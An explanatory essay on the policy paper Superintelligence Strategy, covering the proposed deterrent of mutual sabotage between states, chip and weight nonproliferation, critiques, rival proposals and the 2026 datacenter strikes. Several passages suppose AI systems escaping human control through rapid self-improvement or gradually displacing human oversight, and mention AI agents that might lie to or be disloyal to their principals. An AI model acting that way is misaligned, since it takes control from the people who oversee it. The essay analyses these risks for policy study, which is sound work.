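# Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence between rival states as an alternative to an AI monopoly or world government

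## The paper and its three-part strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper on how states should handle AI that far outperforms people. The authors argue that no state should seek sole control of such AI, because rivals would sabotage the attempt, and that governments can turn this shared vulnerability into a stable standoff. This proposal is the core of a three-part strategy that also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

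The paper has a ten-page standard version and a 32-page expert version. The authors posted the expert version on March 7, 2025 and revised it on April 14. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommended it to people who work on policy.

In March 2025, Hendrycks was director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its Superintelligence Labs, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. Wang therefore leads an effort to build the technology that the paper treats as a danger to the balance of power. Schmidt took over the rocket company Relativity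 Space in 2025, and NASA has since chosen it for a Mars orbiter mission, according to Kovac (2026) in *Ex-Google CEO’s Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission*.

Hendrycks, who still runs the Center for AI Safety, rejected a moratorium with his coauthors in 2025. But at a conference in New York in November 2026, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, he said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but the companies blocked them for years. The panel's moderator said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before.

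### Superintelligence and how it might arrive

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They worry about what a state could do if it alone had such a system. Since the Cold War, the nuclear powers have lived under mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a first strike would bring devastating retaliation. MAD lasts only as long as each side's weapons can survive an attack and reach their targets. A superintelligent AI might end it, for instance by locating an enemy's hidden submarines or designing an effective missile defense. The state that owned the AI would then hold a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over all other states despite their nuclear deterrents.

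The fastest route to that position would be an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. People would no longer set the pace, as they do now when AI assists human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a developer with one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. If the developer made 10,000 copies, they would work around the clock and do as much research as one million people.

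Experiments need chips and take time, so progress would not run a million times faster, but the argument holds even if the recursion sped up the field only tenfold overall. Ten years of progress would then take one year, and a state that started months ahead could finish that year the equivalent of several years ahead.

Even a tenfold speedup is a demanding assumption, though it is far smaller than a millionfold one. Let *f* be the share of research time that extra thinking cannot shorten, such as the wait for a long training run to finish. Even infinitely fast researchers could then speed up research by a factor of at most 1/*f*. A tenfold speedup requires *f* to be at most one tenth, so the AIs would have to find ways to compress at least nine tenths of the time that research now takes. Much of the disagreement about how suddenly superintelligence could arrive is about the size of *f*.

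Wang commented on it in November 2026, after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. In a post that Lichtenberg quotes, Wang wrote that the models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles are specialized know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Experimentation is the sort of work that can keep *f* high.

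In the same post Wang warned of loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. He found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained AI self-improvement. The danger comes from the speed. If each generation of AIs designs its successor within weeks, human developers have to judge systems they did not design and may not understand, and a flaw they miss can pass into every later generation. The paper also covers a slower route, the erosion of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI.

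### Three threats and the responses to them

Rival states are the first threat in the paper, rogue actors such as terrorist groups the second, and uncontrolled AI the third. The strategy has three parts as well, but they do not pair off neatly with the threats. Two of the threats call for more than one response:

| Threat | What could go wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states | One state wins a strategic monopoly, or a country falls behind its rivals in economic and military strength | Deterrence of bids for monopoly; competitiveness |
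| Rogue actors | Terrorists use AI to make biological weapons or to attack infrastructure | Nonproliferation |
| Uncontrolled AI | A hurried recursion escapes human direction, or AI agents cause harm in ordinary use | Deterrence of reckless projects; technical safeguards; legal duties for AI agents |

The deterrent is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which any state that bids for sole dominance through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can threaten everyone else, or loses control and endangers everyone, itself included. Rivals have a motive to stop the project in both cases, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they also have the means, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacenters. They compare the result with mutual assured destruction (MAD) and want states to agree on an escalation ladder,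 a ranked series of hostile actions known to both sides. They predict that states will behave this way and think the standoff already largely exists. They also recommend that states accept the standoff and work to keep it stable, which a reader could think unwise even while accepting the prediction.

### Nonproliferation: chips, weights and safeguards

Deterrence works on an opponent that has something to lose. A terrorist group running a stolen model on rented computers has no large datacenter to threaten, so for such groups Superintelligence Strategy proposes the methods that states have long used to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

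These groups have mostly lacked skill. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo but made nobody seriously ill, because its members had grown a harmless vaccine strain. An AI with the knowledge of an expert virologist could catch that kind of mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that widely available, capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for people to cause catastrophes they could never have caused alone.

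The paper's first measure is to track advanced AI chips as governments track enriched uranium. The comparison is sound in that both are physical goods that are very hard to make and come from few suppliers, so a government that watches the suppliers can know where most of the material comes from. It then has to follow the material through each later sale, with records of who holds how many chips and inspections to confirm that the chips are there. The comparison is weaker on volume, because companies buy enormous numbers of AI chips for ordinary business and nobody buys highly enriched uranium that way. If an inspection finds a few hundred chips missing, the cause may be a clerical error.

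Location checks could take over part of the inspector's job. The authors propose adding them through firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself. For example, a trusted server could send the chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is. An owner with a good laboratory might still get around the firmware. A national intelligence service probably has such a laboratory, but the checks are good enough for their purpose because the authors aim them at terrorists, who probably lack one.

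US chip policy has loosened in at least one respect since the paper came out. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the chip designer Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Chips sold under license to a known buyer can still be tracked, unless the buyer resells them without a record.

The second measure protects model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model can do. Developers may spend billions of dollars to produce them, but a thief who copies the file and has enough hardware can run the model and train away its refusals. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard weights well enough to stop terrorists and criminals, but they deliberately do not ask for security that would stop a superpower. This follows from the deterrent, because states that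 can see into each other's AI projects are less likely to panic about them, and a project sealed against all foreign spying would look like a bid for monopoly.

This middle level of security carries a risk that the paper should take more seriously. When a government steals a model's weights, they can leak from that government too. If the Chinese state copied an American model, keeping it from terrorists would depend on Chinese security as well as American.

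Guarding a model's weights does not help if the developer gives them away. Many companies publish weights so that others can study and adapt their models. Hendrycks and colleagues would allow most of these releases but bar them for models with expert-level skill in virology. The case for this exception is that release is permanent. A company can correct a model that runs on its own servers, or cut off a customer who misuses it, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

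The third measure, for models that stay on the developer's servers, is technical safeguards against misuse. The Center for AI Safety compares these to the screening of orders at companies that make custom DNA, which can refuse to produce the genes of a dangerous virus. An AI developer can likewise train a model to refuse certain requests and can filter the model's inputs and outputs.

These measures achieve little in one country alone. A ban on releasing virology models fails once a capable developer anywhere releases one, so rival powers have to cooperate. Superintelligence Strategy argues that self-interest gives them a reason to, since an engineered pandemic would not stop at a border. It cites as a precedent the Nunn-Lugar program, named for the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. From 1991 the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in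 the former Soviet republics, because neither Washington nor Moscow wanted terrorists to get a stray warhead.

The precedent shows that former enemies can work together on dangerous materials while each keeps a large arsenal. It is a weaker guide to the United States and China, because Russia in the 1990s was short of money and was no longer in an arms race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it during the Cold War, while both were adding to their stockpiles.

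### Competitiveness

The last part of the strategy covers how states should use AI while deterrence and nonproliferation contain the worst dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect much of a country's strength to depend on how well it uses AI, and they write mainly with the United States in mind.

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island. An invasion or blockade could cut off the supply to American developers within days, and a new factory takes years to build. Superintelligence Strategy therefore urges the United States to build up its own manufacturing, even at a higher cost per chip. In March 2025, the Center for AI Safety noted a Wall Street Journal report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was about to announce a $100 billion investment in American plants.

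The same worry about supply applies to drones, which the authors consider essential to a modern military. A country that buys drones or their parts from a rival may lose its supplier at the start of a war. The authors also want armed forces to carefully adopt AI for intelligence work and command.

AI scientists are the other scarce input, and the paper recommends making it easier for them to immigrate because American AI research relies heavily on talent from abroad. This recommendation is consistent with the paper's tolerance of some foreign espionage, since a laboratory that tried to exclude every possible Chinese informant would have to turn away many of the researchers the immigration policy is meant to attract.

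The legal proposals concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. Hendrycks and colleagues would hold agents to duties modeled on those the law already places on people. An agent should take reasonable care not to harm the public, and should not lie. It should also be loyal to the person it works for and keep that person informed, as a good trustee would. Because an AI agent has no savings to lose and can't be deterred by prison, the penalties would have to fall on the companies that build and run the agents. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to soften the economic shock of automation, since a country in political turmoil will compete badly abroad.

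Competitiveness and deterrence can conflict. New chip factories, more researchers and wider military use of AI all make a country stronger within the standoff, but a country preparing to break out of the standoff would want them too. A rival counting datacenters in satellite images will have trouble telling whether the country is preparing to break out.

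## The case against an AI monopoly and central control

A state could break out of the standoff only by reaching superintelligence before its rivals stopped it. Hendrycks and colleagues think no state should try, and their reasoning comes down to three claims:

1. A state that races to superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it.
2. Rivals will not wait to learn which of the two happens.
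3. The race therefore provokes hostile acts, and possibly a war, before anyone can win it.

A state with peaceful intentions would still alarm its rivals by pursuing an AI monopoly, because they cannot be sure of those intentions. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even US allies would have reason to object, since an AI that escaped American control would endanger them too.

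All three claims are predictions. The advice not to race also depends on the judgment that giving up the bid for a monopoly is better than risking war over it. The AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney treated this judgment as a separate step in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), and complained that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not make clear whether its argument is a prediction or a recommendation.

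### The Manhattan Project proposal

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the program's purpose as "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. Hendrycks and colleagues go further than that wording and describe the proposal as a bid for superintelligence and a strategic monopoly. The difference matters less if AGI could soon automate AI research, and a rival government would probably assume that the US was seeking both anyway.

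*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which the US government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. Satellites would easily spot the site, and a rival could attack it before the work was done. Many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, which would give Chinese intelligence more chances to recruit informants.

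The paper maps the possible outcomes of such a project as a branching tree. On one path, the project pulls ahead of China, escapes sabotage and keeps control of a recursion, but the recursion produces neither superintelligence nor a decisive new weapon. The balance of power barely changes, but China condemns the attempt as a severe escalation, so the United States has provoked China for little gain. The three claims leave out the possibility that a state keeps control of an AI that is not powerful enough to dominate anyone.

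For the United States to get its monopoly, its project has to pull ahead, escape sabotage, keep control of the AI and reach superintelligence. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success, assuming the earlier ones had gone well, the chance of completing all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Failure at any step also ends badly. Sabotage would set two nuclear powers against each other, and loss of control could kill everyone. Superintelligence Strategy describes the latter as the worst foreseeable outcome and extreme escalation as the typical one.

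Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the first atomic test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times that.

### The Manhattan Trap

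Katzke and Futerman made a similar case in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), three months before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, and Katzke later contributed to that paper's draft. They start from two assumptions that advocates of a race make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that these assumptions make the race more dangerous.

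If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack a rival's project to build it before the project succeeded. An AI able to defeat the world's armies would also be the most dangerous AI to lose control of. The few people who directed it could overpower the rest of their own country as easily as they could overpower a foreign enemy.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. China might not realize what superintelligence means, in which case the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, though its datacenters and power use would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win, but a race that close would leave the United States no spare time for safety.

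They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If the state believes with probability *p* that its rival is holding back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still keep both sides from racing.

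This result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2. If that value is *w*, holding back is better when *p* is above 1/(11 − *w*). At *w* = 9, the state must be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back. Above 10, it should race no matter what its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. People who want the United States to race are in effect choosing a high *w*, because they expect it to win without a war, keep control of the AI and use its power well. The dispute is mostly about those expectations, and the model can't be used to settle it.

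Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence and check that others comply. They doubt the agreement would need much enforcement, since each side would know how dangerous a renewed race would be. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with most of their diagnosis but expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

### Would superintelligence bring dominance?

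The case for racing and the case against it both assume that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt this. First, AI may keep improving gradually, which would keep China close behind the United States. They estimate that it trailed by about six months in 2025. Second, China could steal the weights of American models. Third, nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough to strike back after an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that political scientist James Fearon also expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

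Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become decisive once one side started a recursion. With the tenfold speedup in the original paper's example, a six-month head start would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Stealing a model would also help the rival less, because the model would go out of date ten times faster. The rival could still use it to start its own recursion, and the outcome might then depend on who had more chips.

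The reply is weaker on nuclear weapons. A recursion speeds up research, but factories still have to build what the researchers design. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that how fast a country could build a missile defense might depend on its existing industry. The defense would also have to be almost perfect. If it had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 300 warheads, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5 percent. Hunting submarines is hard for the same reason, since one that escapes can destroy many cities.

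I would expect this to hurt the case for racing more than the case against it.

 

If superintelligence would not bring dominance, there is little to gain from winning a race to build it, but the race could still frighten China. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. This danger would disappear only if rivals also came to believe that dominance was impossible, but then they would have no reason to threaten sabotage.

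### What the paper says about central control

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a national monopoly along with two other strategies. The first is a hands-off approach with no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, which they consider neither credible nor coherent from a national security perspective. The second is a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers would stop development once their AIs showed certain dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Armed forces want those abilities, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and without verification neither could find out.

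Superintelligence Strategy says much less about international control. It mentions a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together, and compares it to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. Its only objection there is that the idea has attracted less interest from policymakers, which has little bearing on its merits. A later table lists the Baruch Plan as a "high control" option, and the paper consistently recommends medium control.

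Superintelligence Strategy makes no extended case against world government, and its argument against an AI monopoly does not easily apply to one. That argument depends on outside rivals who feel threatened, and a body that included all the major powers would leave few of them. A better objection would be that nobody would be left to stop whoever captured the body. Creating it would also be difficult in practice. Rendall and colleagues expect an international monopoly on advanced AI research to face some of the same obstacles that have long held back international control of atomic energy.

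Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope economic growth will ease tensions until states can begin a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, accepting little risk and negotiating how to divide the benefits. Before then, states might share an off-switch for dangerous projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a way to reach agreements that states can verify and enforce.

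This endpoint looks a lot like the international consortium that the paper covers only briefly. The main difference is that the threat of sabotage comes first and gives states a reason to negotiate. But the paper gives the supervised recursion only one sentence in its conclusion, which does not specify who would supervise it or how they would vote.

### Three rival proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, wants governments to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times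 as many operations as the ban would allow. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

A limit on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms achieve the same results with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit four years from now would produce a model that takes 81 times as much computation to train today. They therefore want to restrict some AI research too, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

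The paper's objection to a voluntary moratorium does not apply to this plan, which has inspections and penalties that start with sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a project. The bigger obstacle is that the political will does not exist yet, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They also admit that the agreement could give governments tools for repression, but think the current path is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

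MIRI's position may be closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues than it seems. MIRI would wait, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the risk of losing control near Compton's three in a million. It is hard to see how anyone could show today that a recursion met that standard, so holding to it could require just as long a wait. Hendrycks moved even closer to MIRI's position in November 2026, when he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs.

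Multi-sovereign deterrence would combine an international body with the threat of sabotage. The body would gather most of the computing power for advanced AI at a few sites and develop AI there, while member states kept the means to shut it down. In one version, about 30 percent of the members could trigger a remote off-switch, and individual states could attack the sites as a last resort if someone took control of the body.

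The proposal responds to a real weakness in a balance between national projects. States with equally good AI could still race to automate their armies and economies. But the proposal would first require the United States and China to give up control of the chips that make them powerful. A minority of members could also threaten to use the off-switch to win concessions on unrelated matters.

Other critics think the United States should keep the option of winning the AI race. Wildeford and Delaney warn that accepting the standoff could lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic. They call a bid for dominance risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without clear rules. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy American lead would also leave time to work on safety.

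Aschenbrenner's case for an American AI monopoly has moral force, because a balance of power protects the Chinese Communist Party's rule as well as American democracy. But it relies on a long run of good luck. Rendall and colleagues argue that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator in the United States.

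### What a balance between states leaves untouched

A balance of power between states does little to protect people from their own government. Rivals have a reason to sabotage AI projects that threaten them, but a government that uses AI to watch and police its own citizens doesn't threaten other states' nuclear arsenals. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in control of a superintelligence could use it to carry out a coup, and argue that the system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Less powerful AI could also make a coup possible if it replaced enough of the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

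The erosion of control is a problem for every state, even if none wants a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a company could let AI write emails, then manage projects, and eventually run whole departments, because competitors that do so are faster. After a while, only other AIs could keep up, and people would lose the skills they need to take over again. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without AI would lose to one that had it. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they would leave people unable to switch the systems off without wrecking the economy.

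Superintelligence Strategy proposes to address this with AI forecasts and fiduciary duties, which would legally require AI agents to be loyal and open. The duties would help a manager who wanted to stay in charge, but not one who had no time to read the agents' reports. Leaders could use the forecasts to see how likely a catastrophe was and how much a given policy would reduce the risk. A government could also use them to see whether it was delegating too much, though relying on them would mean delegating part of its judgment as well.

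Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest giving each citizen a unique key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. They compare this control to workers' power to withhold their labor, which people might lose once AI could do their jobs. This remedy is the most interesting because it distributes power as well as money. But one citizen's share would be tiny, so people would have to withhold their keys together, as workers do in a strike. The keys would also need protection from the government, which could seize the datacenters.

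Superintelligence Strategy calls for rapid and prudent adoption of AI in the economy and the armed forces. This advice is in tension with its warning that people could lose control through rapid adoption under competitive pressure. The paper does call for human approval of severe or escalatory military attacks, and it warns that oversight could shrink to a reflexive click of "accept". But if deterrence closes off the race to superintelligence, states may compete even harder to adopt ordinary AI fastest, and the threat of sabotage does not slow that competition.

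### What governments have favored

Up to December 2026, the US government has mostly favored competition, with some voluntary safeguards. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance", but do not see China publicly acting as if it were racing to superintelligence. The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed a ban on superintelligence that September, but the bill has not become law. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency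 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

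## How the threat of sabotage is meant to work

Superintelligence Strategy predicts that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for an AI monopoly, a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It also recommends that states keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage and agree on rules that stop an attack on a datacenter from growing into a war.

An American official who believed that China would attack the country's datacenters might want to bury them so that it couldn't. Another might doubt that China would dare to attack, but still want a standoff that kept both countries from racing.

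Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. In their abstract, they present it as the AI superpowers' current situation, but in their appendix they describe a dynamic that "may soon exist". They also deny in the appendix that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of MAD, which was not a call for nuclear war. But they go beyond analysis when they advise states to develop better cyberattacks against AI projects.

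In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper conceded that it could have been clearer on this point. In the commenter's version, the descriptive claim is that states can already watch and cripple each other's largest AI projects, and have reason to. The normative claim is that they should preserve this vulnerability even if technology makes AI projects easier to hide or protect.

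*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default, but that they would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to disrupt it. States could therefore end up threatening each other's projects without gaining any stability.

### The escalation ladder

Superintelligence Strategy ranks the hostile acts from spying to open conflict. Each step has a different purpose and gives the target different information:

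| Step | Purpose | What the target learns |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | To find out how advanced a project is and whether it is a threat | Nothing, if the spies are competent |
| Covert sabotage | To slow a project without a confrontation | Perhaps nothing, since training runs often disappoint anyway |
| Overt cyberattack | To disrupt a project openly and show readiness to go further | Someone objects strongly |
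| Physical attack on datacenters | To disable a project after milder measures fail | A rival will risk war to stop it |
| Broader hostilities | To make the whole country pay for the project | The conflict is no longer only about AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues count the theft of a model as covert sabotage, even though the victim keeps its copy, because theft shortens the lead that makes a rival's AI dangerous.

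In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that escalating gradually gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that each step can communicate growing alarm. Covert sabotage does this badly, because a developer who blames a failed training run on bad luck gets no warning. It can delay the rival, but a state that wants to change its rival's mind has to let the rival know that somebody is interfering.

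### How MAIM differs from MAD

The names are similar, but the threats work differently:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for strategic monopoly through AI |
| Threat | Retaliation after the attack | Preemption, by disabling the project before it succeeds |
| What the threat requires | Weapons that survive a first strike | Knowledge of the project and a way to disable it in time |
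| Measure of success | No nuclear war | No destabilizing project for some years, until states agree on something more durable |

Unlike MAD, MAIM does not require forces that can survive a first strike, because the saboteur acts before its rival has a superintelligence to strike with. A state could also sabotage its rival after losing its own AI project. If the United States wrecked China's AI datacenters, China would still have hackers and missiles to use against American ones.

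Wildeford and Delaney had argued that MAD works partly because attacks can be clearly attributed, and that AI lacks this condition. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need it, because a government deciding whether to pay for a $100 billion project cares how likely sabotage is to ruin it, whether or not it could prove who was responsible.

I think this reply is right about what discourages the project, but attribution still matters after an attack. A government that could not identify its attacker might retaliate against the wrong country. Even if it identified the right one, it might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the attacker would depend on its own nuclear arsenal to prevent that. MAIM therefore depends partly on MAD, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it supplements MAD rather than replacing it.

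The argument also does not require the threat to be mutual. A state with no advanced AI of its own can threaten a rival's project, and one successful saboteur is enough to disable it. If three rivals each had an independent 50 percent chance of disabling a project, it would survive only one time in eight.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would probably be defeated. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, such as sanctions that would hurt the invader even if it won. The threat to sabotage an AI project is deterrence by denial, while the threat of broader hostilities, at the top of the escalation ladder, is deterrence by punishment.

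Abecassis notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less likely to escalate. But denial may have to be almost certain to work. Suppose superintelligence is worth *V* to a state, the project costs *C*, and sabotage has a probability *q* of stopping it. The project is worth attempting if (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *C*, so denial works only if *q* is above 1 − *C*/*V*. If superintelligence is worth ten times the project's cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time, and if it is worth a hundred times the cost, more than 99 percent.

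A cautious government might hold back at lower odds. The danger of losing control also reduces *V*, and a government that took it seriously might see little value in the prize. But a government that expected to keep control and dominate the world would be very hard to deter by denial alone. Its rivals would have to threaten punishment, which Abecassis considers far more dangerous.

### Whether sabotage can stop a project

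Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, mostly in very large datacenters that give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these datacenters are hard to hide or move underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A government could try to escape these threats by burying its datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction, so a two-year project would take six to ten years. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, and burial would not protect against hackers or disloyal employees.

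These are good reasons to think sabotage could hurt a project, but stopping a project is harder. Abecassis points out that developers closely track a model's performance during training and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. If they notice the damage after two weeks, they lose about two weeks of work. Sabotage that stayed hidden for longer would set the project back further, but it would have to do serious harm while staying subtle enough to escape notice.

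Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. Abecassis estimates that it affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a developer lost 11 percent of its chips and the rest kept working normally, a training run would take about 12 percent longer. The comparison may understate what an open attack could do, since Stuxnet's designers wanted it to stay hidden.

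Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis as officials of different countries. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going, and Abecassis had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game. He calls this a limited sample. The results also depend on the organizers' assumptions about how much damage an attack would do, which is itself in dispute.

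Distributed training, in which developers train one model at many sites, could make sabotage harder still because no single attack could stop the work. Wildeford and Delaney argue that this trend, along with better algorithms, is making AI less dependent on particular facilities, but they give no figures for how far the trend has gone. Spreading out the chips does not reduce the number a project needs, so a rival could still try to cut off the supply.

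The evidence so far supports only the claim that sabotage can delay a project, perhaps repeatedly. That may be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope to hold off dangerous projects for some years, but not against a state willing to wait as long as it takes to win.

### The datacenter attacks of 2026

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. These were believed to be the first air strikes deliberately aimed at datacenters, as Kahn reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Iran struck the Bahrain site again in July, and the United States attacked a datacenter in Iran, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

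In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, but most customers had resumed work elsewhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

Ukraine then hit five Russian datacenters between October 8 and 18. Three belonged to the technology company Yandex and one to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, while the fifth served the social network VKontakte, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's leading AI developers. The attacks appeared to target the country's AI ambitions, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, and the Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank would say whether the attacks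 had damaged any supercomputers.

The sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's datacenter capacity. By November most services were running again, though full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex recovered about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and lost the rest permanently.

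These recoveries are a poor guide to how an AI project would fare. A bank can copy its records to another datacenter, but a developer that lost its largest cluster would need many thousands of spare chips. Yandex will struggle to replace any chips it lost, because sanctions limit Russia's access to them. A strike on a datacenter does the most lasting damage when the attacker's side also controls the supply of chips. The United States has far more computing power than Russia, so the same number of strikes would probably set it back less.

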